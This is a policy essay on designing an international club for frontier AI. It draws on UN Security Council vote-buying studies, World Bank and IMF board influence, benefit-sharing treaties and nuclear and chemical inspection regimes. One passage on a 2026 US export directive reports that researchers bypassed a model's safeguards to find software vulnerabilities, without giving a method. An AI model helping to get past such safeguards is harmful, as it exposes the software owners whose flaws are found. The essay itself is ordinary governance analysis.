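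### What a Security Council seat pays

The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected members who serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. One standard index gives each permanent member 19.6% of the voting power and each elected member less than 0.2%. By that measure, a strong state would have little reason to court an elected member.

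The United States courts developing countries that hold seats on the UN Security Council by giving them more aid. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, using 5,425 country-year observations. Because the countries that win seats are unusual (Brazil served for 16 years in that period and Paraguay for two), they compared each country's aid in its years on the council with its aid in other years. They also allowed for regional trends and for years when aid rose or fell everywhere. Membership raised the natural logarithm of a country's aid by 0.466, which is an increase of about 59%, or roughly $16 million a year in 1996 prices.

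Rotation helps to show that the seat caused the increase in aid. Countries compete for election, so joining the Council isn't random. But no elected member can serve two terms in a row, so a country leaves on schedule whether or not its wealth or its friendliness to Washington has changed. Aid was at its usual level in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year on the Council and then fell back. If membership had merely drawn attention to a country's poverty, aid should have stayed high afterwards, and if the country had been gaining influence anyway, aid should have started rising sooner.

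Kuziemko and Werker also ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received no extra American aid in the quietest third of years and almost 170% more in the busiest third. Countries plan their campaigns years ahead, so they can't time a term to coincide with a crisis. The average increase of 59% is less certain because it passes only a loose test of statistical significance. The 8% rise in aid from UN agencies is too small to distinguish from zero. In busy years that aid rose by about half, apparently because of UNICEF, the children's agency, which has always had an American head.

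Elected Council members receive similar favours from the lending institutions. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, followed 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global horse trading* (2009), by the same researchers, found that elected members were also more likely to get IMF programmes, and gave some evidence that these came with fewer conditions. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines how Council members voted from 1960 to 2015. It suggests that Washington rewards friendly governments with its own aid, but sends favours through the IMF when American voters would dislike the recipient. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, link a seat to less conflict, so elected members may also be safer.

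All of these are payments to the seat-holder. They show that a strong state values the vote more than the voting index would suggest, but not that the vote limited what the strong state did. Aid may even weaken the check if a government that would have objected accepts it and stays quiet. Kuziemko and Werker could not test this, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and sponsors rarely put forward resolutions they expect to lose.

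In 2003, payment apparently failed to win enough support in the UN Security Council for invading Iraq. The United States reportedly promised elected members rich rewards for backing the use of force, but the resolution never came to a vote. The members who held out, along with France and Russia, denied the United States the UN's endorsement, but it invaded anyway.

### What a board seat pays a borrower

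Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the World Bank's board could expect more than double the funding from the Bank's main lending arm. In an earlier version, *Corporate Misgovernance at the World Bank*, they estimated the average bonus at $60 million and attributed it more to boardroom culture than to votes. The bonus grew when loans were in high demand. This design protects less against bias than the Security Council studies do, because a government that expects to need money may try harder to get on the board.

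The same study found no significant bonus for board members from the International Development Association (IDA), the arm that lends to the poorest countries on easy terms. Board members got more from IDA than other borrowers before 1989, but that advantage disappeared as the Bank came to rely more on staff ratings of each country's policies. A board seat doesn't appear to improve a country's rating either. Denly reports in *Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Aid* that staff started these ratings on their own initiative. Donor governments soon saw that the ratings mattered and pressed for criteria that reflected their own concerns, such as military spending and the environment. Relying on ratings therefore seems to have ended favours for weak board members but not the influence of strong ones.

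The IMF offers a cleaner test because two groups of African countries each share a board seat that passes from member to member in an order set long in advance. In a working paper, *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, Luongo (2025) found that between 1980 and 2019, a country in these groups had about four more loan conditions a year while its national was serving as director or deputy than it otherwise would have.

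Luongo interprets the additional conditions as a favour to the borrowing government, which can blame the IMF for reforms it already wanted and may gain investors' trust by making more commitments. The increase was clearest for conditions on poverty, corruption and the environment, which can make a loan more popular at home, and for labour reforms, which can weaken the unions that organise protests. In Luongo's account, African directors accept American control of most IMF business in return for more say over their own countries' loans.

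The evidence that this was a favour is weaker than the evidence that conditions rose. Borrowers usually dislike conditions that open markets or privatise state firms, and these rose by about as much as the labour conditions did, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Even if Luongo is right, a leader who uses an IMF loan to weaken the unions has gained something many of his citizens would not have chosen.

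Gains of this kind don't spread far beyond the country holding the seat. Edwin Mtei, a former Tanzanian finance minister, recalled in his memoirs that a loan for Tanzania preoccupied him while he was supposed to represent all of English-speaking Africa. The IMF approved a recent loan to Argentina even though, according to press reports Luongo cites, about half of its directors had concerns and suspected the loan rested on the Trump administration's liking for Argentina's president.

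### When the votes themselves moved

In 2010 both the World Bank and the IMF agreed to give developing countries more votes.

| Share of votes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank: "developing and transition" countries, official count | 42.6% | 47.2% |
| World Bank: low- and middle-income countries only | about 35% | about 38% |
| IMF: China | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| IMF: United States | 16.7% | 16.5% |

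The World Bank figures combine the 2010 reform with a smaller step agreed in 2008. In *Protecting Power* (2013), Jakob Vestergaard and Robert Wade showed that the official count of developing countries included some high-income countries. Without them, the developing countries' share of votes rose by less than four percentage points, and rich countries kept more than 60%.

A change of that size could hardly affect what developing countries can do as a group. Voting together, they could already block any decision that needed 85% when they had 35% of the votes. They still can't pass or defeat a simple-majority motion on their own with 38%, and couldn't even with the official 47%. Individual developing countries did gain some weight in coalitions with rich ones.

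The IMF reform moved more than six percentage points of quota, mostly to large emerging economies, and made China the third-largest member. The United States holds a veto over such changes, and Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the members had agreed on it, and the United States kept its veto.

There are few credible estimates of how either reform affected lending. The new vote shares applied to every member on the same day, so there is no similar group of countries that kept the old ones to compare against. Lending also changed in those years for other reasons, including China's rise as a lender and then the pandemic. The third African seat that the IMF added in 2024 may eventually allow a better test, since smaller groups will give each country its turn in the seat sooner.

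Campaigners still want much the same things. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) asks for more African board seats, groups of 10 or 12 countries instead of more than 20, and a double majority on policies that affect borrowers. Only the double majority would give borrowers a new power to block policies.

### How states respond when they dislike the votes

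Donors who lose control of an organisation's common fund can earmark their money instead, which means giving it to the same organisation on condition that it goes to a particular country or purpose. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Erin Graham and Alexandria Serdaru (2020) argue from the case of climate finance that earmarking and voting power substitute for each other, so donors rely more on earmarking where they have fewer votes.

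Suppose a donor pays 100 a year into a fund and controls the board. The members then adopt equal voting, and the donor responds by paying 30 into the common pool and earmarking the other 70. Poor countries have a majority on the board, but the board controls only 30. They have more say over that 30, and they may be better off than if the donor had left and paid nothing. Someone who looked only at the voting rules would overestimate how much power had moved.

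States that feel underrepresented can also create new institutions. Luongo cites research showing that the denial of fair representation at the World Bank led countries to create and join other development banks. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed in 2014 to found the New Development Bank, in which the five founders have equal votes. China then led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016, the month the IMF reform took effect. The bank's most important decisions need 75% of the votes, and China, its largest shareholder, holds about 26%, enough to veto them. The United States has a similar veto at the IMF, to which China had objected for years.

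These banks gave borrowers another source of loans, which probably strengthened their bargaining position more than a few percentage points of votes at the World Bank did. The founders could provide this alternative because one lender's money can replace another's. A borrower can build the same road with a loan from Beijing as with one from Washington.

### Decisions that weaker members did change

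Christoph Mikulaschek's *Minor powers' influence in international organizations* (2014) provides the strongest evidence that elected members shape what the Security Council does. African governments divide their three elected seats by region, so a region has a member on the Council in some years and not in others. Mikulaschek compared those years for African countries in civil war between 1990 and 2013. When a region had a member on the Council, the UN deployed on average 938 more peacekeepers to each civil-war country there and gave the missions larger budgets. He used permutation tests to check how often a gap that large would appear if the years of representation had fallen at random.

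The permanent members pay more than half of the peacekeeping budget, and they agreed to spend more of it where the African members wanted, so this is more than a bribe. Mikulaschek sees it as strategic restraint, in which great powers share some influence to get unanimous resolutions because these carry more authority. Stone describes strong states overriding the rules when the stakes are high, whereas Mikulaschek describes what happens when their stakes are fairly low, as they would be over an extra battalion in Liberia.

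Elected members have also proposed their own resolutions. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022* recounts that in December 2016 Malaysia, New Zealand, Senegal and Venezuela took up a resolution on Israeli settlements that Egypt had submitted for the Arab Group, and brought it to a vote. It passed because the United States abstained. The resolution set no penalty, and Israel kept building settlements. That year, five elected members also got a resolution adopted on protecting hospitals and medical staff.

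More seats seem to have helped. The Council's only formal enlargement took effect in 1965 and raised the number of elected members from six to ten. It did not change the vetoes, but USIP, an American peace institute, credits it with giving elected members new ways to change how the Council works. When the five permanent members agree, they now need four elected votes to pass a resolution instead of two, and any seven elected members can block one by refusing to support it.

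Habits limit how much of this power the Security Council's elected members use. France, Britain and the United States have traditionally drafted most resolutions, often giving elected members the text with a warning that the permanent five had already agreed on it. International Institute for Peace's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026) describes how the elected members demanded a share of the drafting. The choice of a UN secretary-general also depends on them more than most accounts suggest. They cast two-thirds of the votes in each informal poll, and a candidate must win their support as well as avoid a veto, according to Global Observatory's *The Votes That Make a Secretary-General* (2026).

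None of this lets elected members compel a permanent member. When Russian strikes killed at least 30 civilians in Ukraine in June 2026, the Council held an emergency session, but Russia blocked any meaningful response, according to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*. Elected members can refuse to endorse what a great power does, and they can shape joint projects that it is willing to support. A frontier AI council with similar powers could probably get an incumbent to send more engineers to an African health programme, but it would be much less likely to make one pause a training run.

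### Buying a vote on a training run

The aid studies imply that votes can be cheap. In busy years, an elected Security Council member received about $45 million in extra US aid (in 1996 prices), or roughly $95 million today. At that price, an incumbent that needed to win over four members of an AI board before its next training run would pay $380 million a year, about 6% of the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project a leading run will cost in 2028. Members would ask for more once they saw what their votes were worth, but the incumbent could afford much more.

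An AI incumbent could also influence votes through access to its model, which would give it more leverage than money. A donor who dislikes a vote can cut next year's aid, but it can't take back a road that the borrower has already built. An incumbent that provides its model over the internet can slow the service, offer a weaker version or switch it off the day after the vote, much as Washington's order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Borrowers can turn to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but a country that lost access to a model could turn only to the other incumbent, because the treaty would forbid everyone else to build a competing one.

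Incumbents would still have some reason to keep weaker members content. In Luongo's account, the United States grants favours at the IMF because it wants the organisation to stay legitimate and fears that members will find alternatives. An AI club needs other countries to keep abstaining from building advanced models, so a walk-out by many members could do the incumbents considerable harm in the early years, when some of those countries could still build them. Incumbents would become less willing to make concessions as their lead grew, unless a council vote decided something they could not do alone, such as renewing the permissions on their chips.

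Designers can make votes harder to buy. IDA's experience suggests giving each country access to AI services by a published formula, so that an incumbent has less to offer as a reward, although the incumbents would then fight over the formula. Secret ballots would also help, because a government that can't check how a member voted has less reason to pay for the vote. But they would also prevent excluded states that share a seat from checking how their representative voted. A compromise would be to keep each ballot secret until the training run had ended and then publish it. An incumbent could still promise to pay after publication, but the member selling its vote would have to trust the incumbent to keep that promise.

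## Enforcing duties to share benefits

A published formula for sharing AI services helps excluded states only if the incumbents deliver the services. A benefit charter is a written duty on incumbents to share the gains of a restricted technology. Frontier AI has no such charter, but governments have made comparable promises about nuclear power, seabed mining, the ozone layer and vaccines, and have kept some much better than others.

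| Agreement | Who owes the benefit | Legal form | What happens on default | What recipients got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | All parties able to help | Treaty | Nothing specified | Civil nuclear aid, but no peaceful explosions |
| Law of the Sea (1982) | Mining companies | Treaty, through mining contracts | Fines or loss of the contract | No technology, because a 1994 agreement dropped the duty |
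| Montreal Protocol (as amended in 1990) | Developed countries | Treaty | Poorer states can ask to be excused from their targets | More than $4 billion |
| Pandemic influenza framework (2011) | Makers of vaccines, medicines and tests | Contracts with the World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO can hold the firm to its contract | Cash now, and a claim on future vaccines |
| COVAX (2020) | Donors and vaccine makers | Pledges and purchase contracts | Very little | Less than half the doses planned for 2021 |
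| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Participating manufacturers | Contracts with WHO, still unwritten | Undecided | Nothing yet |

### A vague promise and a strict one

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every party's right to civil nuclear technology and obliges parties that can help others develop it to do so. It sets no amounts, deadlines or penalties. Non-nuclear states did get help, much of it through IAEA projects in medicine and farming. But members pay for the agency's inspections mainly through compulsory dues, while the projects rely on voluntary contributions.

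Suppliers also decide what to withhold. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of equipment for enriching uranium. In 2008 the group exempted India from its ban on most civil nuclear trade, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India thus obtained many of the benefits for which other countries had given up the right to nuclear weapons.

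In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let only five states keep nuclear explosives, so Article V promised the others these benefits at a price that excluded research costs. No country ever received the service. The technique spread radioactivity and made little commercial sense, and the United States ended its programme in 1977, so non-nuclear states lost little. An AI charter's promise of access to a named model could become worthless in the same way within a year or two. A safer charter would promise access to whatever AI the incumbent's own hospitals and companies are using.

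The 1982 Law of the Sea convention imposed a much stricter duty. A company that wanted to mine the deep seabed had to agree to sell its mining technology, on fair commercial terms, to the International Seabed Authority's own mining arm if that body couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market. A company that broke this promise risked a fine or the loss of its contract. President Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because of this duty, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. The 1994 agreement set the duty aside and left the Authority's mining arm and developing countries to look for technology on the open market or in joint ventures. No company had begun commercial mining, so none ever had to sell its technology under the duty.

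The duty with the toughest penalty was therefore the one that never operated, as we would expect from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about treaty depth. A simpler duty in the same convention did survive. A company applying to mine generally has to identify two areas of equal value, and the Authority reserves one of them for its own mining arm or for developing countries. The company can't default later, because it hands over the second area before it gets its own contract. Companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts in such areas, although a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, owns both companies.

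### Why the ozone money arrived

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developing countries' capacity to meet their targets would depend on funding and technology from developed countries. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received this help may notify the other parties, who then decide what to do. Until they meet, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it, though no country seems to have needed the clause.

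China and India had a strong bargaining position while outside the protocol, because their growing output of refrigerators could have undone cuts made elsewhere. The new fund opened with $160 million for its first three years and a promise of $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. Developing countries largely met their 2010 deadline for ending the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of the chemicals.

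Paying in stages also helped. If a country spends 100 on new factories hoping that donors will repay it, and they change their minds, it loses the whole 100. If it instead converts its factories in ten steps and the donors pay 10 before each, it loses nothing if they stop paying, and the donors lose at most 10 if the country takes the money and does not do the work.

Donors had their own reasons to pay. A country that kept using the chemicals would have damaged the ozone layer over Europe and America too, and some of the money bought substitutes made by Western companies. The sums were also small for rich countries.

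### Contracts with vaccine makers

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led WHO's members to unanimously adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. The framework covers samples from a global network of laboratories that track influenza. Manufacturers that use the network owe WHO an annual cash contribution (WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*). Companies that receive samples of potential pandemic viruses also sign contracts, and those for vaccines and antiviral medicines set the percentage of production that WHO will get during the next pandemic (WHO's *Influenza*).

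By its fifteenth year the framework had collected $350 million and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That page reports more than 100 contracts, many of them with universities and laboratories. A WHO statement in AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) reports 19 contracts with makers of pandemic products, eight of them signed in 2025, and more than 900 million secured vaccine doses. The 11% and 900 million figures imply total production of about 8 billion doses, which would probably take the world's factories a year in good conditions.

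Anne Huvos, who heads the PIP Framework's secretariat, calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health (*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*). Firms have paid cash under it, but no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so no firm has yet had to ship the vaccine it promised. Rich governments hold contracts with the same companies. The European Commission, for example, has reserved 85 million doses of GSK's pandemic vaccine (*GSK to supply Europe with 85mn pandemic flu vaccines*, European Pharmaceutical Review).

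COVAX, the scheme to supply COVID-19 vaccines to all countries, shows how such promises can fail. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not ship its billionth until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had ordered early and in bulk while COVAX was still raising money. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 the Indian government halted most vaccine exports to deal with an epidemic at home. Some of the supply COVAX was counting on was not under contract. IFPMA, the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, reported in *R&D-based pharma industry's innovative partnership to meet urgent global supply needs* (2021) that Sanofi and GSK had signed a "Statement of Intent" to provide 200 million doses if regulators approved their vaccine. European regulators did not approve it until November 2022.

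A contract with a company cannot secure delivery if the company's government blocks exports. India's export halt stopped the Serum Institute from shipping vaccine, whatever its contracts said. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia made the manufacturer CSL supply Australians before filling an American order. Contracts with firms make delivery more likely when the host government is indifferent, but they also need a matching promise from that government not to interfere.

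### The unfinished pandemic annex

After COVID-19, developing countries wanted firm guarantees. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, comes closer to giving them than any earlier health treaty. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to give WHO rapid access to vaccines, medicines and tests in a pandemic, with a target of 20% of production as it is made. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of production and supply the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

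A manufacturer that doesn't take part has no duties under the agreement. The duties on technology transfer are also weak, because Article 11 repeatedly limits them to transfers "as mutually agreed". According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), negotiators settled this point last, after some countries had insisted on a strictly voluntary approach. On export bans, Article 12 requires only that the system work in a way that facilitates manufacture and export.

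The benefit-sharing system in the WHO Pandemic Agreement needs an annex that governments have not yet agreed on. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year and widened the negotiators' mandate to include "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that both main proposals, from African countries and the European Union, include binding contracts. The proposals differ over when the duty to share begins and whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms.

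More than 80 states had proposed standard contracts that would link access to pathogens to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that applying the full terms to early research could slow it, burden small firms and tempt users to bypass the system. The EU's negotiator dismisses the developing countries' position as a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

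Developing countries insist on this order because they cannot take back what they share. Chinese scientists put the genome of the COVID-19 virus in a public database in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly (KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026)). Once a sequence is public, its country of origin can no longer withhold it, but the company that makes the vaccine can still decide who gets it first.

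The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without an agreed annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Negotiators reported significant progress and plan three more sessions by March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The target is still May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries can't start ratifying the agreement until the annex exists (Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*), and 60 countries must approve the agreement before it has legal force, according to The Independent. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, will not be bound (BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*).

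### Nineteen days in June

Under an AI club, an excluded state would also give up its chance to stay near the frontier, which is hard to recover. In return, it would probably get access to the incumbents' models over the internet. Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how quickly such access can end.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public, with strong safeguards, while a small group of partners used Mythos 5 for cyber defence. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled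 both models for all customers that day because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the danger down. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments.

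Foreign users had no part in the settlement. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing, but made no comparable promises to its foreign customers. US organisations also got access first. The "certain trusted partners" for whom the government cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June (Fortune, 2026) were US organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

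The order also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models along with everyone else. Next time, Americans may keep their access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that AI companies consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, so Washington would face less domestic pressure to relent.

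The government did have a security reason, and a safe club would need some power to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. But the club could use the same power to cut off excluded states for other reasons, and those states would have no way to contest the reason given.

### Which benefits the giver can take back

| Benefit | How the giver can withdraw it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
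| Model access over the internet | Switch it off within hours | Work already done with the model |
| Chips | Stop new deliveries, or let built-in permissions expire | Installed chips, for a few years, if they have no remote lock |
| Money | Stop the next payment, or freeze deposits in its own banks | Money already spent or held elsewhere |
| Equity | Tax it, seize it or cancel the right to it | Past dividends and a legal claim |
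| A copy of the weights | It cannot | An ageing model, if it has chips to run it |

A state that receives its share of the benefits as money can still lose access to it. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Washington could likewise block dividends from an American AI project if the receiving state left them in New York.

Most of the benefits that Forethought's plan offers states in good standing are revocable, including access to the project's models. The draft treaty also promises "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" without defining the share or the resources. A state that lost its good standing would also lose its equity, whereas ordinary shareholders keep their shares when they quarrel with management.

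Some conditions are reasonable, because members need a way to respond if a state in good standing starts a secret frontier programme. But the penalty should match the breach, and the draft does not require this. A better clause would let members suspend future payments while leaving past dividends and existing shares alone, and would send disputes to a panel that the incumbents did not appoint.

### Owning shares in the developers

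In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed open global investment, in which private companies would develop AGI under their host government's regulation and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. Foreign states that bought shares would get part of the profits through ordinary company law, without waiting for a treaty, and could start immediately with companies that are already listed. Critics object that the model would also give founders and early investors huge fortunes.

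Poor countries would have trouble affording enough shares to matter. One percent of a company worth $1 trillion costs $10 billion, more than the annual budget of many governments. Forethought's proposal of free equity is more generous in this respect.

The larger problem is expropriation. If AGI makes a company worth a large part of the world economy, its host government will be tempted to take the gains, which it can do without seizing shares. Suppose foreign governments own 10% of a company that pays out $500 billion in a year, so they are due $50 billion. If the host puts a 60% tax on dividends leaving the country, they get $20 billion. Bostrom accepts that the host could tax the profits, though he considers rates approaching 100% confiscatory and incompatible with his model. The host's legislature would decide how high a tax is acceptable. The government could also move the most valuable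 work into a national security agency, which pays no dividends.

Investment treaties let foreign owners take such disputes to arbitration, but owners who win may still struggle to collect. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company the state had broken up. More than ten years later the shareholders were still pursuing Russian assets through foreign courts.

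Foreign shareholders would have some protection if they held the same shares as American pension funds, since seizing the whole company would then hurt American voters. But a government could tax only foreign shareholders without hurting those voters, just as it could use nationality checks to cut off only foreign users. Foreign ownership would probably survive ordinary greed for a long time, but it is less likely to survive a crisis in which the host government believes it needs the company's entire output.

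### Paying early and holding deposits

The Montreal Protocol's link between money and obligations would be hard to copy in an AI club. China's threat to keep producing refrigerators with the old chemicals was as credible in year ten as in year one. But an excluded state's threat to resume frontier development weakens over time, as B's did in the example of A and B, so a clause releasing it from its promise if the benefits stopped would be worth little after a few years.

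There is a case for delivering a large part of the benefits in the first few years, while the excluded states can still credibly walk away. Irrevocable benefits such as chips, trained engineers and copies of older models should come first, and access to the newest models could follow. The incumbents would reply that a state might take the benefits and cheat. Under a 1994 deal North Korea was due 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year for freezing its plutonium programme, and in 2002 the United States accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment. Delivering benefits in small steps limits that risk, as it did for the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund, but it also slows delivery when excluded states need it early, so negotiators would have to choose between the two.

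A deposit could cover the later years. Suppose an incumbent owes the excluded states $100 billion a year and keeps three years' payments in a bank in a third country. If it misses a payment, or cuts off a state that an independent panel finds to be in compliance, the bank releases the money without the incumbent's consent. Holding the deposit outside the dollar system would be wise, because Washington can pressure any bank that needs to clear dollars. A $300 billion deposit would not deter a government that expected to gain trillions by defaulting, but the excluded states could buy many chips with it.

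The same device could work for models. The incumbent would lodge an encrypted copy of the weights with several custodians in other countries, who could release it to the excluded states if those states lost access without good cause. A government that switched off the service, as Washington did in June, could then no longer withhold the model itself. Because nobody could recall released copies, it would be reckless to deposit a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so the deposit would have to be limited to older or narrower systems. Excluded states would also need enough chips of their own to run them. But a health ministry planning a decade ahead might prefer a year-old model that nobody can switch off to the latest one on terms that could change at short notice.

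## Inspection of the strongest states by rivals and by outsiders

A deposit pays out only if someone can show that an incumbent has broken its promise, and an incumbent is unlikely to report its own breach. Inspectors therefore need access to its data centres. A rival of similar strength can gain entry by offering the same access in return. A neutral agency or a weaker state cannot offer comparable access, so it usually sees only what the strong state agrees to show.

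### What rivals have let each other see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them in front of each other's inspectors. Each could also visit the other's declared missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. Each stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a legal long-range missile, parts of which looked much like a banned one, so the Americans could measure what left the gate and X-ray part of it.

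These inspection rights ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. More inspections might not have settled the matter, because the inspections had mainly covered sites the two governments declared.

Later treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons without abolishing them, which is closer to what a club would do with AI. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. New START replaced it in 2011 with simpler rules and up to 18 inspections a year for each side, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile. The hosts exposed its front end, keeping each warhead covered, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation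 detector. This let the inspectors learn how many warheads the missile carried while learning almost nothing about how they worked.

A few visits can deter a lot of cheating. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, and each of ten visits a year checks one missile at random. The chance of catching at least one overloaded missile is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in the first year and more than 99% over five years. Inspectors would have less time to catch a forbidden AI training run. If the run lasted four months and each visit had the same one-in-ten chance of finding it, the chance of catching it before it finished would be only about 30%.

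The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume, complaining that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. Washington responded by withholding its data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, almost six years after the last inspection.

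Under New START, the United States and Russia each admitted inspectors because the other did, so a dispute over something else could stop the inspections. Reciprocal inspection would be harder to arrange for AI because the United States and China have such different amounts of computing power. If the United States has five times as much as China, American officials may feel that they are revealing five times as much. Non-nuclear states had no part in New START's inspections. The inspectors reported to Washington and Moscow, which published only summary totals.

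Two rivals that inspect each other can agree to overlook the same breach, so outsiders need to inspect them too. Argentina and Brazil have such an arrangement. Both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule, and in 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA inspects alongside them under a four-party agreement, so other countries don't have to rely on the two neighbours' reports about each other. A club of the United States and China would need a similar arrangement.

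Secrecy was still a problem for neutral inspectors. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens, saying it wanted to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a better view of the pipes around the centrifuges without seeing the centrifuges.

### What strong states have let outsiders see

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states each have a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA inspect some civil sites. The state draws up the list and can leave off anything connected with its security, and the agency chooses which of the listed sites to inspect. The United States has offered nearly 300 sites, and in recent years the IAEA has inspected one of them, a store of surplus plutonium in South Carolina. The agency inspects roughly a dozen sites across the five states, out of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under its safeguards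 worldwide.

The agency sensibly chooses few sites because its budget is limited and it learns very little from checking a civil reactor in a country with thousands of warheads. The original purpose of these inspections was mostly fairness. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their competitors', so President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil sites as well. An AI club could easily end up with the same arrangement, with inspectors visiting the incumbents' commercial data centres but not their military ones.

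Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must open its declared chemical factories to inspectors. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The host can't refuse the inspection, but it can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms.

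The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States, so foreign chemists cannot repeat the analysis. The convention has no such exemptions, and any other party could copy them. An AI treaty would also need each legislature to pass an implementing law, and outsiders would have to read those laws as carefully as the treaty.

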